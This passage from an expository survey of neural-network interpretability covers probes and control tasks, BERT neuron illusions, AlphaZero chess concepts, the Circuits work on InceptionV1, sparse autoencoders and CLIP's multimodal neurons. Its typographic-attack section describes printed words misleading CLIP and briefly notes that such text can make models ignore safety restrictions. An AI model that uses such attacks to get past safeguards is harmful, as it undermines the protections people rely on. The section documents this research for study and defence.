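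"Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT" proposed that word senses occupy a smaller subspace of BERT's 768 dimensions, since a trained projection to 128 dimensions kept the accuracy of identifying word senses at 71.2%. But a random projection of the same size reached 69.6%, so most of that accuracy doesn't depend on a special subspace. The paper's best evidence came from using "and" to join pairs of sentences that used the same word in different senses. Across 25,096 pairs, this raised the share of cases in which the word's vector lay closer to the wrong sense from 2.43% to 8.23%. Adding a random sentence did not have this effect.

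### What a probe can learn by itself

A probe learns from labelled examples, so it may pick up the task itself instead of revealing what the network has already worked out. For example, it could memorise that "dog" is a noun if the activations merely identify the word. Hewitt and Liang measured this risk with control tasks. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45 parts of speech, so that "dog" might always be a preposition. No knowledge of grammar helps with these tags, and a probe can only memorise them word by word. They defined

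selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe gained 0.1 percentage points on the real task, but it could memorise almost any set of tags. Its high accuracy is therefore weak evidence about what ELMo encodes. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, is the usual way to restrain a probe, but it did not reliably help.

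Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. ELMo's second layer gave 96.6% accuracy, slightly lower than the first, but its selectivity was higher (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggested that word identities are easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe without showing that the layer encodes grammar better. Even on an untrained version of the network, a linear probe reached 96.3% accuracy. Tenney and colleagues used probes with hidden layers, so this criticism applies to their work, though they partly guarded against it by counting only improvements over the bare word vectors.

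Other researchers agreed that probes need a baseline but disputed the use of control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that control tasks are a poor imitation of linguistic tasks. A control task gives each word a single tag, so the best strategy is to memorise the tags, whereas in a linguistic task "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own method scored as the least selective on control tasks, which contradicted its other tests. It questioned the assumption that accuracy on random tags comes from the probe alone. The objection is fair, because the probe has to recover the word from the activations before it can apply the tag. Low selectivity is a reason to doubt a probe, but it does not prove that the network lacks the property.

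Researchers still compare probes with controls, and these comparisons matter more now that developers use probes to monitor deployed models. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Patching in activations from early in the reasoning succeeds more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. All 50 real probes in the main analysis beat their controls.

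### One neuron, several meanings

A neuron can also appear to have a clear meaning that disappears on other text. For *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues searched for the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. Among questions from the website Quora, the top sentences were about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, they began with dates and described historical events. In novels, they described people taking out or handling objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Each dataset alone would have suggested a convincing label for the neuron.

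To find out how common this was, the Google team drew sets of ten sentences from four datasets. Each set contained the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction, or sentences chosen at random. Two people judged each set without knowing whether its sentences were top-ranked or random. Both found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets for neurons (80%), 27 of the 33 for random directions (82%) and 4 of the 29 random sets (14%). On average, a neuron showed 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets.

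The patterns were therefore mostly real, but they didn't show that the neuron was special. The top sentences along almost any direction resemble each other, as the top images do in a late layer. Each dataset also occupies its own region of BERT's space, so the pattern changes from one dataset to the next. Some patterns may also have come from the judges. One judge found 23 patterns in 40 sets, while another found 40 in 25 sets.

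The counts and control confirm what Szegedy and colleagues had reported from looking at images in 2013. But the "neurons" here are single entries of BERT's output vectors. Like the axes of the residual stream, these entries have little special status, so neurons and random directions could be expected to score alike. The result is weaker evidence about neurons inside an MLP or the LSTM unit that OpenAI had found.

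Bolukbasi and colleagues did find some directions with a stable meaning. They sorted sentences into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a given word's frequency steadily rose or fell across the groups. By chance, this would happen for 1.7% of neuron-word pairs. It happened for 23% to 30% within a single dataset, but only about 1.6% of pairs showed the same trend in all four datasets. They advised researchers to test every interpretation on several datasets.

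Researchers later used the phrase "interpretability illusion" in a different dispute, about experiments that copy part of an activation vector between runs. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected that Makelov et al.'s definition would also reject intuitive and desirable explanations.

### Comparing whole representations

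Probes require someone to name a property beforehand. Two other methods from Google researchers and their colleagues, SVCCA (2017) and CKA (2019), measure how similar two layers or two networks are overall. Both start by running the same inputs through each network. SVCCA keeps the directions in which the activations vary most, then finds pairs of directions, one from each network, whose values rise and fall together, and averages their correlations. For each network, CKA subtracts the average activation, makes a table of the dot products between every pair of inputs' activation vectors, and measures how well the two tables match. Suppose two inputs give (1, 0) and (−1, 0) in one network, and (0, 2) and (0, −2) in another. Different neurons are active, but one table is four times the other, so CKA gives the maximum score of 1. CKA ignores only rotations and changes of overall scale, while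 SVCCA also largely ignores uneven stretching of the directions it keeps. This difference matters when a layer has more neurons than there are inputs, because enough stretching can then make almost any two sets of activations match. Neither method identifies what the representations encode, even when it gives a high similarity score.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero

BERT learned from human writing, so it is not very surprising that its activations reflect human grammar. DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero was a harder test because it learned only by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the result, which a search procedure uses to explore possible continuations. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) tested whether the network had developed concepts that human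 chess players use. The team included former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, and PNAS published the study in 2022.

Their concepts were functions that a computer can calculate from a position, such as whether a player has both bishops. Some came from the scoring rules of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, and the team wrote 116 others. They took positions from 100,000 human games and trained linear probes, with an L1 penalty, on each layer's 16,384 activations. They did this at many points during a million training steps. For numerical concepts, they measured success as

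r² = 1 − Σ(c − g)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

Here c is the true value for a position, g is the probe's prediction and c̄ is the average value. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. As controls, the team trained probes on the raw board and on random numbers in place of a concept.

Many concepts became easier to predict from about 32,000 training steps, around when the network's choice of opening moves also changed quickly. The probes could predict almost nothing about Stockfish's overall score early in training, but from 64,000 steps they predicted it with an r² above 0.75 after ten layers. They could also predict whether the opponent threatened checkmate, which suggests that the network itself looks at least one move ahead. For some concepts, including threats, accuracy peaked in an early layer and then fell. The network may have used that information and discarded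 it, or encoded it in a form that a linear probe can't detect. A few concepts, mostly about pawns, were never predictable. A second training run gave very similar results.

The team examined the probe's worst predictions of Stockfish's score and found 12 positions that the probe rated much better for White than Stockfish did. White could take Black's queen in all 12. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange of pieces, so its network has to account for a capture on the next move. Stockfish's scoring rules don't have to, because its search continues until the exchange is over.

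McGrath and colleagues wrote that their probes show correlation, not causation. The network might represent something that only accompanies a human concept. Testing for causation by changing the position is difficult because changing one chess concept can change another. For example, if a queen shields its king from attack, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check. Changing the activations directly avoids this problem but may push the network into a state that never occurs in play.

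### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Probes like these can find only concepts that people already have. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for ones that people lack. They compared the sequence of moves that AlphaZero's search preferred with worse sequences that it had rejected. They then searched for a direction *v* with few non-zero entries that satisfied

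*v* · z⁺ ≥ *v* · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's activations in the preferred and rejected sequences. Such a direction might represent the reason for the choice. They used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, separated by 75 rating points, disagreed about the best move.

Among concepts that people had already labelled, the method worked better for the presence of pieces, where the condition held in 99% of test cases, than for Stockfish's concepts, where it held in 76%. The team also reported that strengthening a concept's direction inside the network made the network's moves fit the concept better. The earlier AlphaZero study did not include this kind of intervention.

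They then kept only the candidates that were teachable and novel. To test whether a concept was teachable, they trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on example positions and checked whether it chose the stronger version's moves in new positions for the same concept. It improved much more with these examples than with random positions from AlphaZero's games. The teachability test removed 97.6% of the candidates. They judged a concept novel if activations from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct its direction better than activations from human games could. This removed 27.1% of the remainder.

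Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in example positions, and took a second test. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often the second time. In one example, most players would continue an attack on the king's side by capturing with a rook, but AlphaZero retreats its queen to regroup on the other side of the board.

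The study shows that very strong players can learn something from positions selected by a direction inside a network. Its four participants are too few to reliably estimate how much other players would gain. Comparing scores before and after also cannot separate learning a concept from getting used to puzzles whose answers are AlphaZero's moves. The scores measure agreement with AlphaZero, not success in later games. A grandmaster may also have taken a different idea from the examples than the one the direction represents, since several ideas could lead to the same move. The claim that the concepts are new to humans rests mainly on the comparison with recorded games, and players may know ideas that rarely appear in them.

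## Reading algorithms from the weights, 2018 to 2021

The AlphaZero studies found chess concepts in the network's activations but did not explain how the network computes them from the position. That explanation has to come from the weights, and researchers had rarely looked at weights beyond a network's first layer. First-layer weights multiply pixels, so a person can see what they do, but a weight of 0.3 between two hidden neurons can't be interpreted without knowing what the neurons detect.

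Feature visualization offered a way around this problem, because a picture of what a neuron detects can serve as its name. In 2018 Chris Olah began to explain neurons in InceptionV1 by their weights. Gabriel Goh, Nick Cammarata and others on OpenAI's Clarity team extended the work. From March 2020 they published it in the online journal Distill as a series called the Circuits thread. *Thread* (Cammarata, Carter and colleagues, 2020) introduced the series.

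### Three claims

The opening article, *Zoom In*, made three claims about neural networks. Olah and colleagues called the claims speculative and compared them to three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Biologists still accept two of Schwann's claims, but the third, about how cells form, was badly wrong.

The claim about features is that they are the basic units of a network, that they correspond to directions, often single neurons, and that people can understand them. It would be false if researchers who carefully studied a neuron or direction usually could not describe it, or if their descriptions kept failing on new images. The claim is harder to refute than it sounds because a layer has infinitely many directions, so anyone who cannot explain a neuron can suppose that nobody has found the right direction yet.

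The claim about circuits is that weights connect features into computations that people can also understand. This claim makes sharper predictions, because a researcher who understands a circuit should be able to say what editing one of its weights will change. If the prediction is wrong, that account of the circuit is refuted. The general claim would fail if the weights between well-understood features usually looked arbitrary. Olah and colleagues wrote that they had expected a mess but found orderly structures, often with symmetries.

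The universality claim is that similar features and circuits form across different networks and tasks. It would be false if separately trained networks relied on unrelated features, or built the same feature in different ways. Circuits research could continue, but researchers would have to study each new network from scratch. Olah and colleagues thought researchers would in that case have to focus on a few networks especially important to society.

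### Ten neurons that detect curves

The team chose a family of ten neurons in layer mixed3b as its main test case. These neurons detect curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, and each responds most strongly to a different orientation. Most researchers accept that networks contain edge detectors, but many doubt that they contain detectors for ears or faces. Curves are only slightly more complex than edges, and a computer can draw as many as an experiment needs.

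*Curve Detectors* focuses on one of the ten, neuron 379, which is active on about 11% of image patches. Feature visualization produced a curve every time, even when the team optimized the images to differ from each other. But many of the photographs that activated the neuron most strongly showed clocks, so it might have been a clock detector.

The team worked out which neurons in the previous layer, mixed3a, had caused the activation. This is much easier than attributing an output to pixels many layers away, because each neuron in the previous layer contributes its activation times its weight before the ReLU. The team used feature visualization to turn these contributions into a drawing for each photograph, and the drawings showed curves.

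Cammarata also sorted more than 800 image patches by hand without seeing how strongly each had activated the neuron. His four categories were curves in the right orientation, imperfect curves, curves in an opposing orientation, and unrelated images. The categories matched the activations well, and the strongest activations came almost entirely from curves. But strong activations are very rare. After the team adjusted for how often each level of activation occurs, the neuron was weakly active or inactive on most of the patches he had labelled as curves.

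The article attributes this partly to labelling errors and argues that frequency is the wrong measure. It proposes weighting each activation by its contribution to the neuron's average output. Suppose a neuron outputs 10 on 1% of patches, 0.5 on another 10%, and 0 on the rest. The strong activations contribute 10 × 0.01 = 0.10 to the average and the weak ones 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05, so the strong ones account for two thirds of the output although they are ten times rarer. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of neuron 379's output.

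That leaves 45% for patches in which Cammarata had seen no suitable curve. The team made drawings for these patches too, and many showed faint curves that he had missed. This evidence is weaker than it appears because the drawings come from the neurons of mixed3a, some of which are early curve detectors. The drawings could therefore look curved even when those neurons were responding to something else.

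The experiments with artificial curves avoided the problem, because the researchers knew what each image contained. Some simple drawings raised a neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. The activation fell as the curve turned away from the orientation that produced the strongest response, while colour and brightness made little difference. Angles produced weaker responses than curves, but the responses grew stronger as the team rounded the corners. The experiments also exposed a weakness: changes in orientation or radius that a person could barely see sometimes shifted the activation by several standard deviations.

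When the team rotated photographs of curves, each neuron's response faded as the next one's grew. Together the ten neurons covered the full circle of orientations, apart from two large gaps and some smaller ones. The team suggested that "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves in two orientations, help fill the gaps. They never explained why curve detectors also respond to short lines at right angles to the curve. One possible reason they considered was that many curves in photographs, such as those of wheels and clocks, have such lines. Another was that the response is a side effect of how the network builds the detectors.

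*Zoom In* concludes from this evidence that curves activate these neurons, and that anything else that activates them must be rare or have a weaker effect.

### How the weights build a curve

The network builds its curve detectors over several layers. Early neurons respond to edges at a particular angle, and later ones combine these into detectors for lines and small curves. In conv2d2, the third layer, curve neurons also respond weakly to the opposite orientation, so a neuron for arches is slightly active for cups. The early curve detectors in mixed3a still do this, but those in mixed3b do not.

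Each neuron in mixed3b receives input from a 5 × 5 grid of positions in the previous layer, so 25 weights connect it to any one type of earlier neuron. For an early curve detector with the same orientation, the positive weights form a curve across the grid, surrounded by weights that are negative or close to zero. The later neuron therefore responds when there is a suitably oriented piece of curve at each point along this larger curve. For early detectors with the opposite orientation, the weights along the curve are negative, which probably explains why the unwanted second response disappears.

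A smaller invented example shows how this works. Suppose a neuron receives input from detectors for rising, flat and falling lines at three positions, with these weights and a bias of −1:

| Earlier detector | Left | Middle | Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rising line | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Flat line | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Falling line | −1 | 0 | 1 |

An arch rises on the left, is flat in the middle and falls on the right. If each matching detector outputs 1, the neuron outputs 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2. A straight horizontal line gives 0 + 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. A cup falls on the left and rises on the right, so it gives −1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = −2, which the ReLU turns into 0.

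Rotating an arch by half a turn makes a cup. The rotation swaps left and right, but a rising line still rises. Swapping the left and right columns of the table therefore produces a cup detector. InceptionV1's weights have the same symmetry. From one curve detector to the next, the pattern of weights rotates along with the preferred orientation. The team called this equivariance, and it meant that explaining one detector largely explained the others. In the curve circuit, it reduced what they had to explain by a factor of about 50.

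The published diagrams simplify the network in two ways. InceptionV1 uses one set of weights to combine its channels into a smaller number, then applies a second set of 5 × 5 weights. The team multiplied the two sets together, which ignores a ReLU between them. The diagrams also leave out many small connections whose purpose the team did not know.

### Writing the weights by hand

An account based on the largest weights may sound right but omit something the computation needs. To test their account, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, built curve detectors from scratch. They set every weight by hand to follow the algorithm they had described, without copying the trained weights or training new ones. The original circuit has about 50,000 weights.

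They then showed artificial curves to both sets of neurons. The handmade neurons responded approximately as the trained ones did across a range of radii and orientations. This is stronger evidence than a convincing diagram, because neurons built from a description that left out an essential step would not have worked.

The handmade neurons coped less well than the trained ones with varied colours and textures, so the description was missing whatever gives the trained neurons that tolerance. Researchers can also replace the trained neurons in the original network with handmade ones and measure how much of its accuracy returns. This is a harder test than using drawn curves, because the rest of the network has to use the handmade neurons to classify photographs.

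### Dog heads facing left and right

ImageNet has more than a hundred classes of dog, and many neurons in InceptionV1 help tell them apart. One of these neurons responds to a dog's head whichever way it faces. Olah and colleagues found that it is built from a circuit spanning four layers. This circuit is more elaborate than the simplest design, which would add up the evidence for eyes, fur and snouts regardless of their arrangement.

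Two parallel pathways detect heads facing left and heads facing right, and at each step the weights between the pathways are inhibitory. A later neuron then responds to either. If *l* and *r* are the evidence for the two directions, a minimal version is

L = max(0, *l* − *r*)

R = max(0, *r* − *l*)

head = L + R

A clear left-facing head, with *l* = 3 and *r* = 0, gives 3, and so does a clear right-facing one. A jumble of dog parts with *l* = 3 and *r* = 3 gives 0. A neuron that added *l* and *r* would give the jumble 6, twice what it would give a real head.

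The positions of the weights fit this account. Neurons for a head with a neck, for example, receive positive input from head detectors only on the side where the head should be. Olah and colleagues called the general pattern "unioning over cases" and expected to find it in other circuits. They noted that some connections bypass the two pathways, so the later neuron does not depend entirely on those pathways. They planned to test the account by editing the weights, but *Zoom In* supports it only with the weights and pictures of the neurons.

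### A car feature spread over dog neurons

A neuron in mixed4c detects cars by combining earlier detectors for windows, car bodies and wheels. It responds to windows at the top of its patch and wheels at the bottom. If this is right, an upside-down car should activate the neuron less, even though all the parts are present.

The weights from the car neuron lead to many neurons in the next layer that seem mainly to detect something else, especially dogs, and the network has no neuron just for cars in that layer. Neurons like these, which respond to unrelated things, are called polysemantic. The best-known example is unit 55 of mixed4e, which responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

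Polysemantic neurons make circuits hard to read. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships, and researchers cannot tell from its value which ones matter. They could build the curve detectors by hand because nearly all the neurons involved seemed to have one meaning each.

In the car circuit, the network first separated cars from dogs, and later layers then mixed them together in the same neurons. This suggested that polysemantic neurons can form even when a network is able to tell two things apart. Olah and colleagues called this mixing superposition. They proposed that it saves neurons, since the number of nearly perpendicular directions in a layer can far exceed its number of neurons. If cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place, later layers can still use the other active neurons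 to work out which is present.

This explanation fits the weights, but *Zoom In* supports it with only one circuit. Showing that the network benefits from this mixing would require evidence that later layers recover the car feature from the dog neurons, and that a network with spare neurons would use separate ones for cars and dogs.

### Hand-picked examples and OpenAI Microscope

The team's published examples may be unusually successful ones. Curves, cars and dog heads are a tiny part of InceptionV1, and Google's researchers had chosen that network for earlier work because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful. The Circuits thread partly addresses this concern with a survey of all the neurons in the first five layers, including some that the team could not categorise. But those layers have the simplest features. The team selected the dog-head and car circuits as illustrations, and they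 come from later layers that the survey does not cover.

The high-low frequency detectors are better evidence against the related suspicion that researchers find only what they expect. These neurons respond when one side of an image patch has fine detail and the other side is smooth, as often happens where a sharp object stands in front of a blurred background. The team had not predicted these neurons and was puzzled by them at first, but later understood that they help detect the boundaries of objects.

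OpenAI also let others check neurons that its team had not selected. In April 2020, it introduced Microscope as a collection of visualizations of every significant layer and neuron in eight vision models. For each unit, the site could show feature visualizations, the photographs that activated the unit most, and plots of its response to artificial images (InfoQ, 2020). Every unit had its own page, so researchers who disagreed about a neuron could be sure they were looking at the same one.

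### The labour of understanding one family

The team expected to spend a week on the curve detectors but spent months. At that rate, nobody could study even one modern network completely. *Curve Circuits* described a circuit of 50,000 weights, about the largest that anyone had understood in such detail at the time. The largest language models already had hundreds of billions of weights.

*Curve Detectors* replies that most of those months went into refinements. It says that the basics of the family were clear at first glance, and that a feature visualization together with some photographs is usually strong evidence of what a neuron does. Later work weakens this reply. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that a unit's top examples can suggest a different meaning in each dataset, and Geirhos and colleagues built neurons whose visualizations were entirely misleading. If a first glance can be wrong,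 the months of checking are necessary. Symmetry is a better reason for hope, because it reduced the work on curves without lowering the standard of evidence. But nobody knew how much symmetry other parts of a network would have, especially in a language model.

Other researchers have since automated part of the search. *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (2022) starts from a chosen feature and removes the connections that seem least important to it, in the hope that the few left will compute nearly the same value. It tests several ways of scoring importance on networks trained on ImageNet. Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, assemble circuits for a given photograph by measuring how sensitive neurons are to one another. For one photograph in ResNet-50, their method found 20 circuits. Both methods reduce the time it takes to find the relevant connections.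 A person still has to work out what those connections compute, and polysemantic neurons make that as hard in a small circuit as in a large one.

### Do the same circuits form everywhere?

Universality had the least support of the three claims, and Olah and colleagues called their evidence for it anecdotal. They had seen curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in four well-known networks (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a ResNet). They had also seen some of these low-level features in networks trained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs, and in simple networks they had trained on ImageNet themselves.

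Earlier studies had found that different networks develop highly correlated neurons and similar representations overall. *Zoom In* points out that this does not prove that they learn the same features, because a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies would also be highly correlated. Measures such as SVCCA and CKA have the same limitation. A convincing test would first establish what several neurons in each network detect, using the kinds of experiments run on the curve detectors, and then compare the weights between those neurons.

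The existing examples are also the ones most likely to recur. Any network that classifies photographs has to find the edges of objects, and detecting curves helps with that whatever the classes are. Dog-head detectors are useful only if the training set contains dogs, and networks trained on scenes develop different features in their later layers. The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that image networks often learn similar early features. There is little evidence on whether they connect those features in the same way.

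### The missing curve detectors

The gaps between the curve detectors' orientations were still there in 2024, when researchers had a new method for finding directions. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied sparse autoencoders to the network's first five layers. A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation vector x as

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) *d*ᵢ

Each *d*ᵢ is a learned direction, fᵢ(x) is the activation of the corresponding latent, and b is a constant vector. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the total activation of the latents, so only a few are active at once. Gorton's autoencoder for mixed3b had eight latents for every neuron it was trained to reconstruct.

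In an invented example, three neurons output (2, 1, 0) for a curve that opens to the left and (2, 0, 1) for one that opens to the right. The first neuron responds equally to both and looks polysemantic. An autoencoder with one latent for each of these two output vectors needs only one active latent per curve, and each latent has a single meaning. The layer's outputs already distinguished the two curves, but the first neuron's output alone did not.

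Gorton repeated the team's experiment with artificial curves on the autoencoder's latents. Some latents closely matched the known curve neurons, and others responded to orientations that no neuron had responded to. This supports an important part of the 2020 account, because it shows that the family of curve detectors was more complete than it had seemed. The missing detectors were directions that involved several neurons.

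The double curve neurons provided a more direct test of superposition. The autoencoder split one of them, neuron 359 of mixed3b, mainly into three latents, one for each of its two curves and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty. As the penalty rose, the double latent's maximum activation fell and those of the two single-curve latents grew, as expected if the network represents the two curves separately. But the penalty might favour this split even if the network does not represent them separately. Checking whether later neurons use the two curves differently would help to distinguish these explanations.

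Other latents explained neurons that had been hard to interpret. The autoencoder split neuron 44 in conv2d1, which the 2020 survey could not categorise, into detectors for changes in brightness at various angles, for colour contrast and for more complex edge patterns. It also split a neuron in mixed3b that responded to boundaries, especially those with fur on one side, into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur.

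Gorton calls the paper "a very early report" and presents selected examples without measuring how common they are, so the old objection to hand-picked examples still applies. She did take one precaution missing from many earlier studies, examining photographs from ten levels of activation instead of only the strongest. She does not report changing any of the latents to see how the network's output responded.

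She also wrongly assumed that each feature would stay within one of mixed3b's parallel branches, so she had trained that layer's autoencoder only on the branch with 5 × 5 patches. When she later trained one on the whole layer, many features were spread across several branches, and even the most concentrated had only about 80% of its weight in the 5 × 5 branch. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated, so the new ones remain valid, but an autoencoder trained on one branch will miss features that several branches represent together.

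## Neurons in CLIP and the theory of superposition, 2021 to 2022

InceptionV1 learned from a fixed list of labels, such as "fireboat". In January 2021 OpenAI announced CLIP, a network that learned from captions instead. OpenAI researchers soon found neurons in CLIP that responded to a subject, such as Spider-Man, in photographs, drawings and written words.

### A network trained on captions

OpenAI described CLIP, short for Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training, in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). OpenAI trained the network on 400 million images from the internet, each paired with text. One part of CLIP turns an image into a vector, and the other does the same for text. Training adjusts both parts so that an image's vector is more similar to the vector of its own caption than to those of other captions.

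Once trained, CLIP can sort pictures into classes that nobody trained it to recognise, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes one caption per class, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and CLIP picks the caption whose vector is most similar to the image's vector.

### Neurons that respond to a subject

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Olah and colleagues examined the image part of four CLIP models. In one model, neuron 244 of the penultimate layer responds to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, comic-book drawings of him, spiders, and a picture of the word "spider". The team called such neurons multimodal. By contrast, a person detector in InceptionV1 responds to photographs of faces but hardly at all to drawings of faces or to text.

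For each neuron they looked at feature visualizations, the images that activated it most, and the English words that activated it most when drawn as pictures. Ordinary feature visualization works badly on a neuron that responds to several kinds of image, because it blends them or shows only one. The team therefore chose a theme, such as faces or text, trained a linear probe on an earlier layer to recognise that theme, and maximised

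f(g(x)) + *w* · (g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)))

Here g(x) is the earlier layer's activations, f turns them into the neuron's activation, *w* holds the probe's weights, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The product in brackets estimates how much each earlier activation contributes to the neuron. The second term rewards images that activate the neuron through the chosen theme. With the theme "face", the pictures for the emotion neurons showed faces that were smiling, crying or wide-eyed with shock. The probe also influences the pictures, so a face in one is weak evidence that the neuron responds mainly to faces.

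The team checked 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer and judged 76% of them interpretable, 18% polysemantic and 6% unexplained. Because the sample was small, the true share of interpretable neurons could be anywhere from 64% to 88%. The team also reported that single neurons were easier to interpret than random directions, but as in 2017, this claim was based on experience, not measurement.

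The team sorted CLIP's neurons into families, including people, emotions, religions, holidays, brands, art styles, colours and seasons. About 4% of the neurons responded to a region of the world. Many of these reacted to the region's place names, buildings, clothing and wildlife, and to its position on an unlabelled map. The feature visualization of a neuron for South Africa contained the word "Imbewu", which the team then learned was the name of a South African television drama.

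Other associations were harmful. One neuron responded to the words "terrorism" and "attack" and also to "Islam" and "Muslim". OpenAI reported another that responded both to dark-skinned people and to gorillas.

### Strong and weak activations

The images that activate a neuron most strongly can give a misleading picture of what it responds to, so the team also studied weaker responses. For a neuron that responded to Donald Trump, they collected about 650 images that activated it to different degrees and sorted them by hand. Of the images that activated it above 30 standard deviations, more than 90% were related to Trump. Photographs of people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence, activated the neuron less strongly, and photographs of Martin Luther King Jr. gave it a negative value before the ReLU. A very strong activation therefore almost always indicates an image related to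 Trump, but these figures don't measure how many pictures of Trump the neuron misses.

An East African neuron in CLIP responded most strongly to flags, country names and other national symbols, but its medium activations, which were far more common, mostly depended on people's ethnicity. A researcher who looked only at the top images would have labelled it a detector of national symbols and missed most of what it did.

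### The comparison with the human brain

In 2005, neuroscientists recording from epilepsy patients found a brain cell that responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, drawings of her and her written name. Goh and colleagues pointed out that the Spider-Man neuron behaves in much the same way. They also found a Star Wars neuron that resembled one from a later brain study.

The researchers compared CLIP's neurons to topics, because captions can mention things together that don't look alike. They did not conclude that CLIP has "grandmother neurons", each reserved for one person. The neuron for Barack Obama also responds weakly to Michelle Obama, and CLIP recognises most people by a combination of neurons. The comparison with the brain rests on a few matching responses and is not evidence that the brain and CLIP produce those responses in the same way.

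### Combinations of neurons

CLIP distinguishes many more emotions than it has emotion neurons. To find out how, the team took phrases such as "I feel jealous" and calculated which image neurons would raise the match with each phrase. "Jealous" was roughly a success neuron plus a grumpy neuron, and "bored" was roughly a relaxed neuron plus a grumpy one. The team edited the lists of neurons by hand, which probably made them look tidier. But they also tested the lists by running CLIP on a blank image and raising the activation of the strongest neuron on each one, and the score for the corresponding word rose.

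Some concepts did not break down in this way. CLIP could often tell that a photograph showed San Francisco, and sometimes which neighbourhood, but OpenAI found no San Francisco neuron and no sensible sum of neurons, such as "California" plus "city", that represented it. OpenAI suggested that the information lay along a direction or in some more complicated arrangement. Even a complete list of readable neurons would therefore leave out some of what the network represents.

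### The typographic attack

Multimodal neurons respond so strongly to words that a written label can outweigh the object it is attached to. When the team put false handwritten labels on household objects, such as an apple, CLIP often identified the object as what the label said. They called this a typographic attack. It takes only pen and paper, and people can see it, unlike the adversarial examples of 2013.

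To measure how often it works, they printed a word at the same eight places on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. One photograph of a chihuahua had "Chihuahua" as its top class, with a probability of 17.5%. With "pizza" printed on it, the top class was "pizza", at 83.7%. They counted an attack as successful if the intended class came first, and left out photographs that CLIP had already put in that class. The classifier was a linear probe on CLIP's activations, which got 74.2% of the unaltered photographs right. These are four of the nine attacks:

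| Printed text | Intended class | Pixels changed | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| trash | waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

The best attacks succeeded on 97% of the photographs. An arbitrary word would probably do worse, because the team had searched for words that worked. They found six of the nine words by trying the names of ImageNet classes.

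The team found the other three, "trash", "meow" and "$$$", by looking at neurons, and these are more relevant to interpretability. One neuron responded to both piggy banks and the string "$$$". As with the baseball and the whale in the activation atlases, the team used what they had learned about the network to predict an error and then produced it. They did not report switching the neuron off to check that the error depended on it.

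A later study of a different kind of network, *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023), did include such a test. It found neurons in a language model that became active for particular image content once the model received images as well as text. Changing these neurons' activations could remove a concept from the caption the model wrote. In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt described the effects of individual CLIP neurons on the output as short combinations of text descriptions, and used the results to generate adversarial images automatically.

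The weakness has lasted. *Reading Isn't Believing* (Noever and Miller Noever, 2021) soon fooled CLIP with other combinations of text and images. *SCAM* (2025) tested photographs of real objects with misleading words attached and found that the words also affected larger models that answer questions about images. According to *Towards Mechanistic Defenses Against Typographic Attacks in CLIP* (2025), such text can also get a model to ignore its safety restrictions.

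### From image networks to transformers

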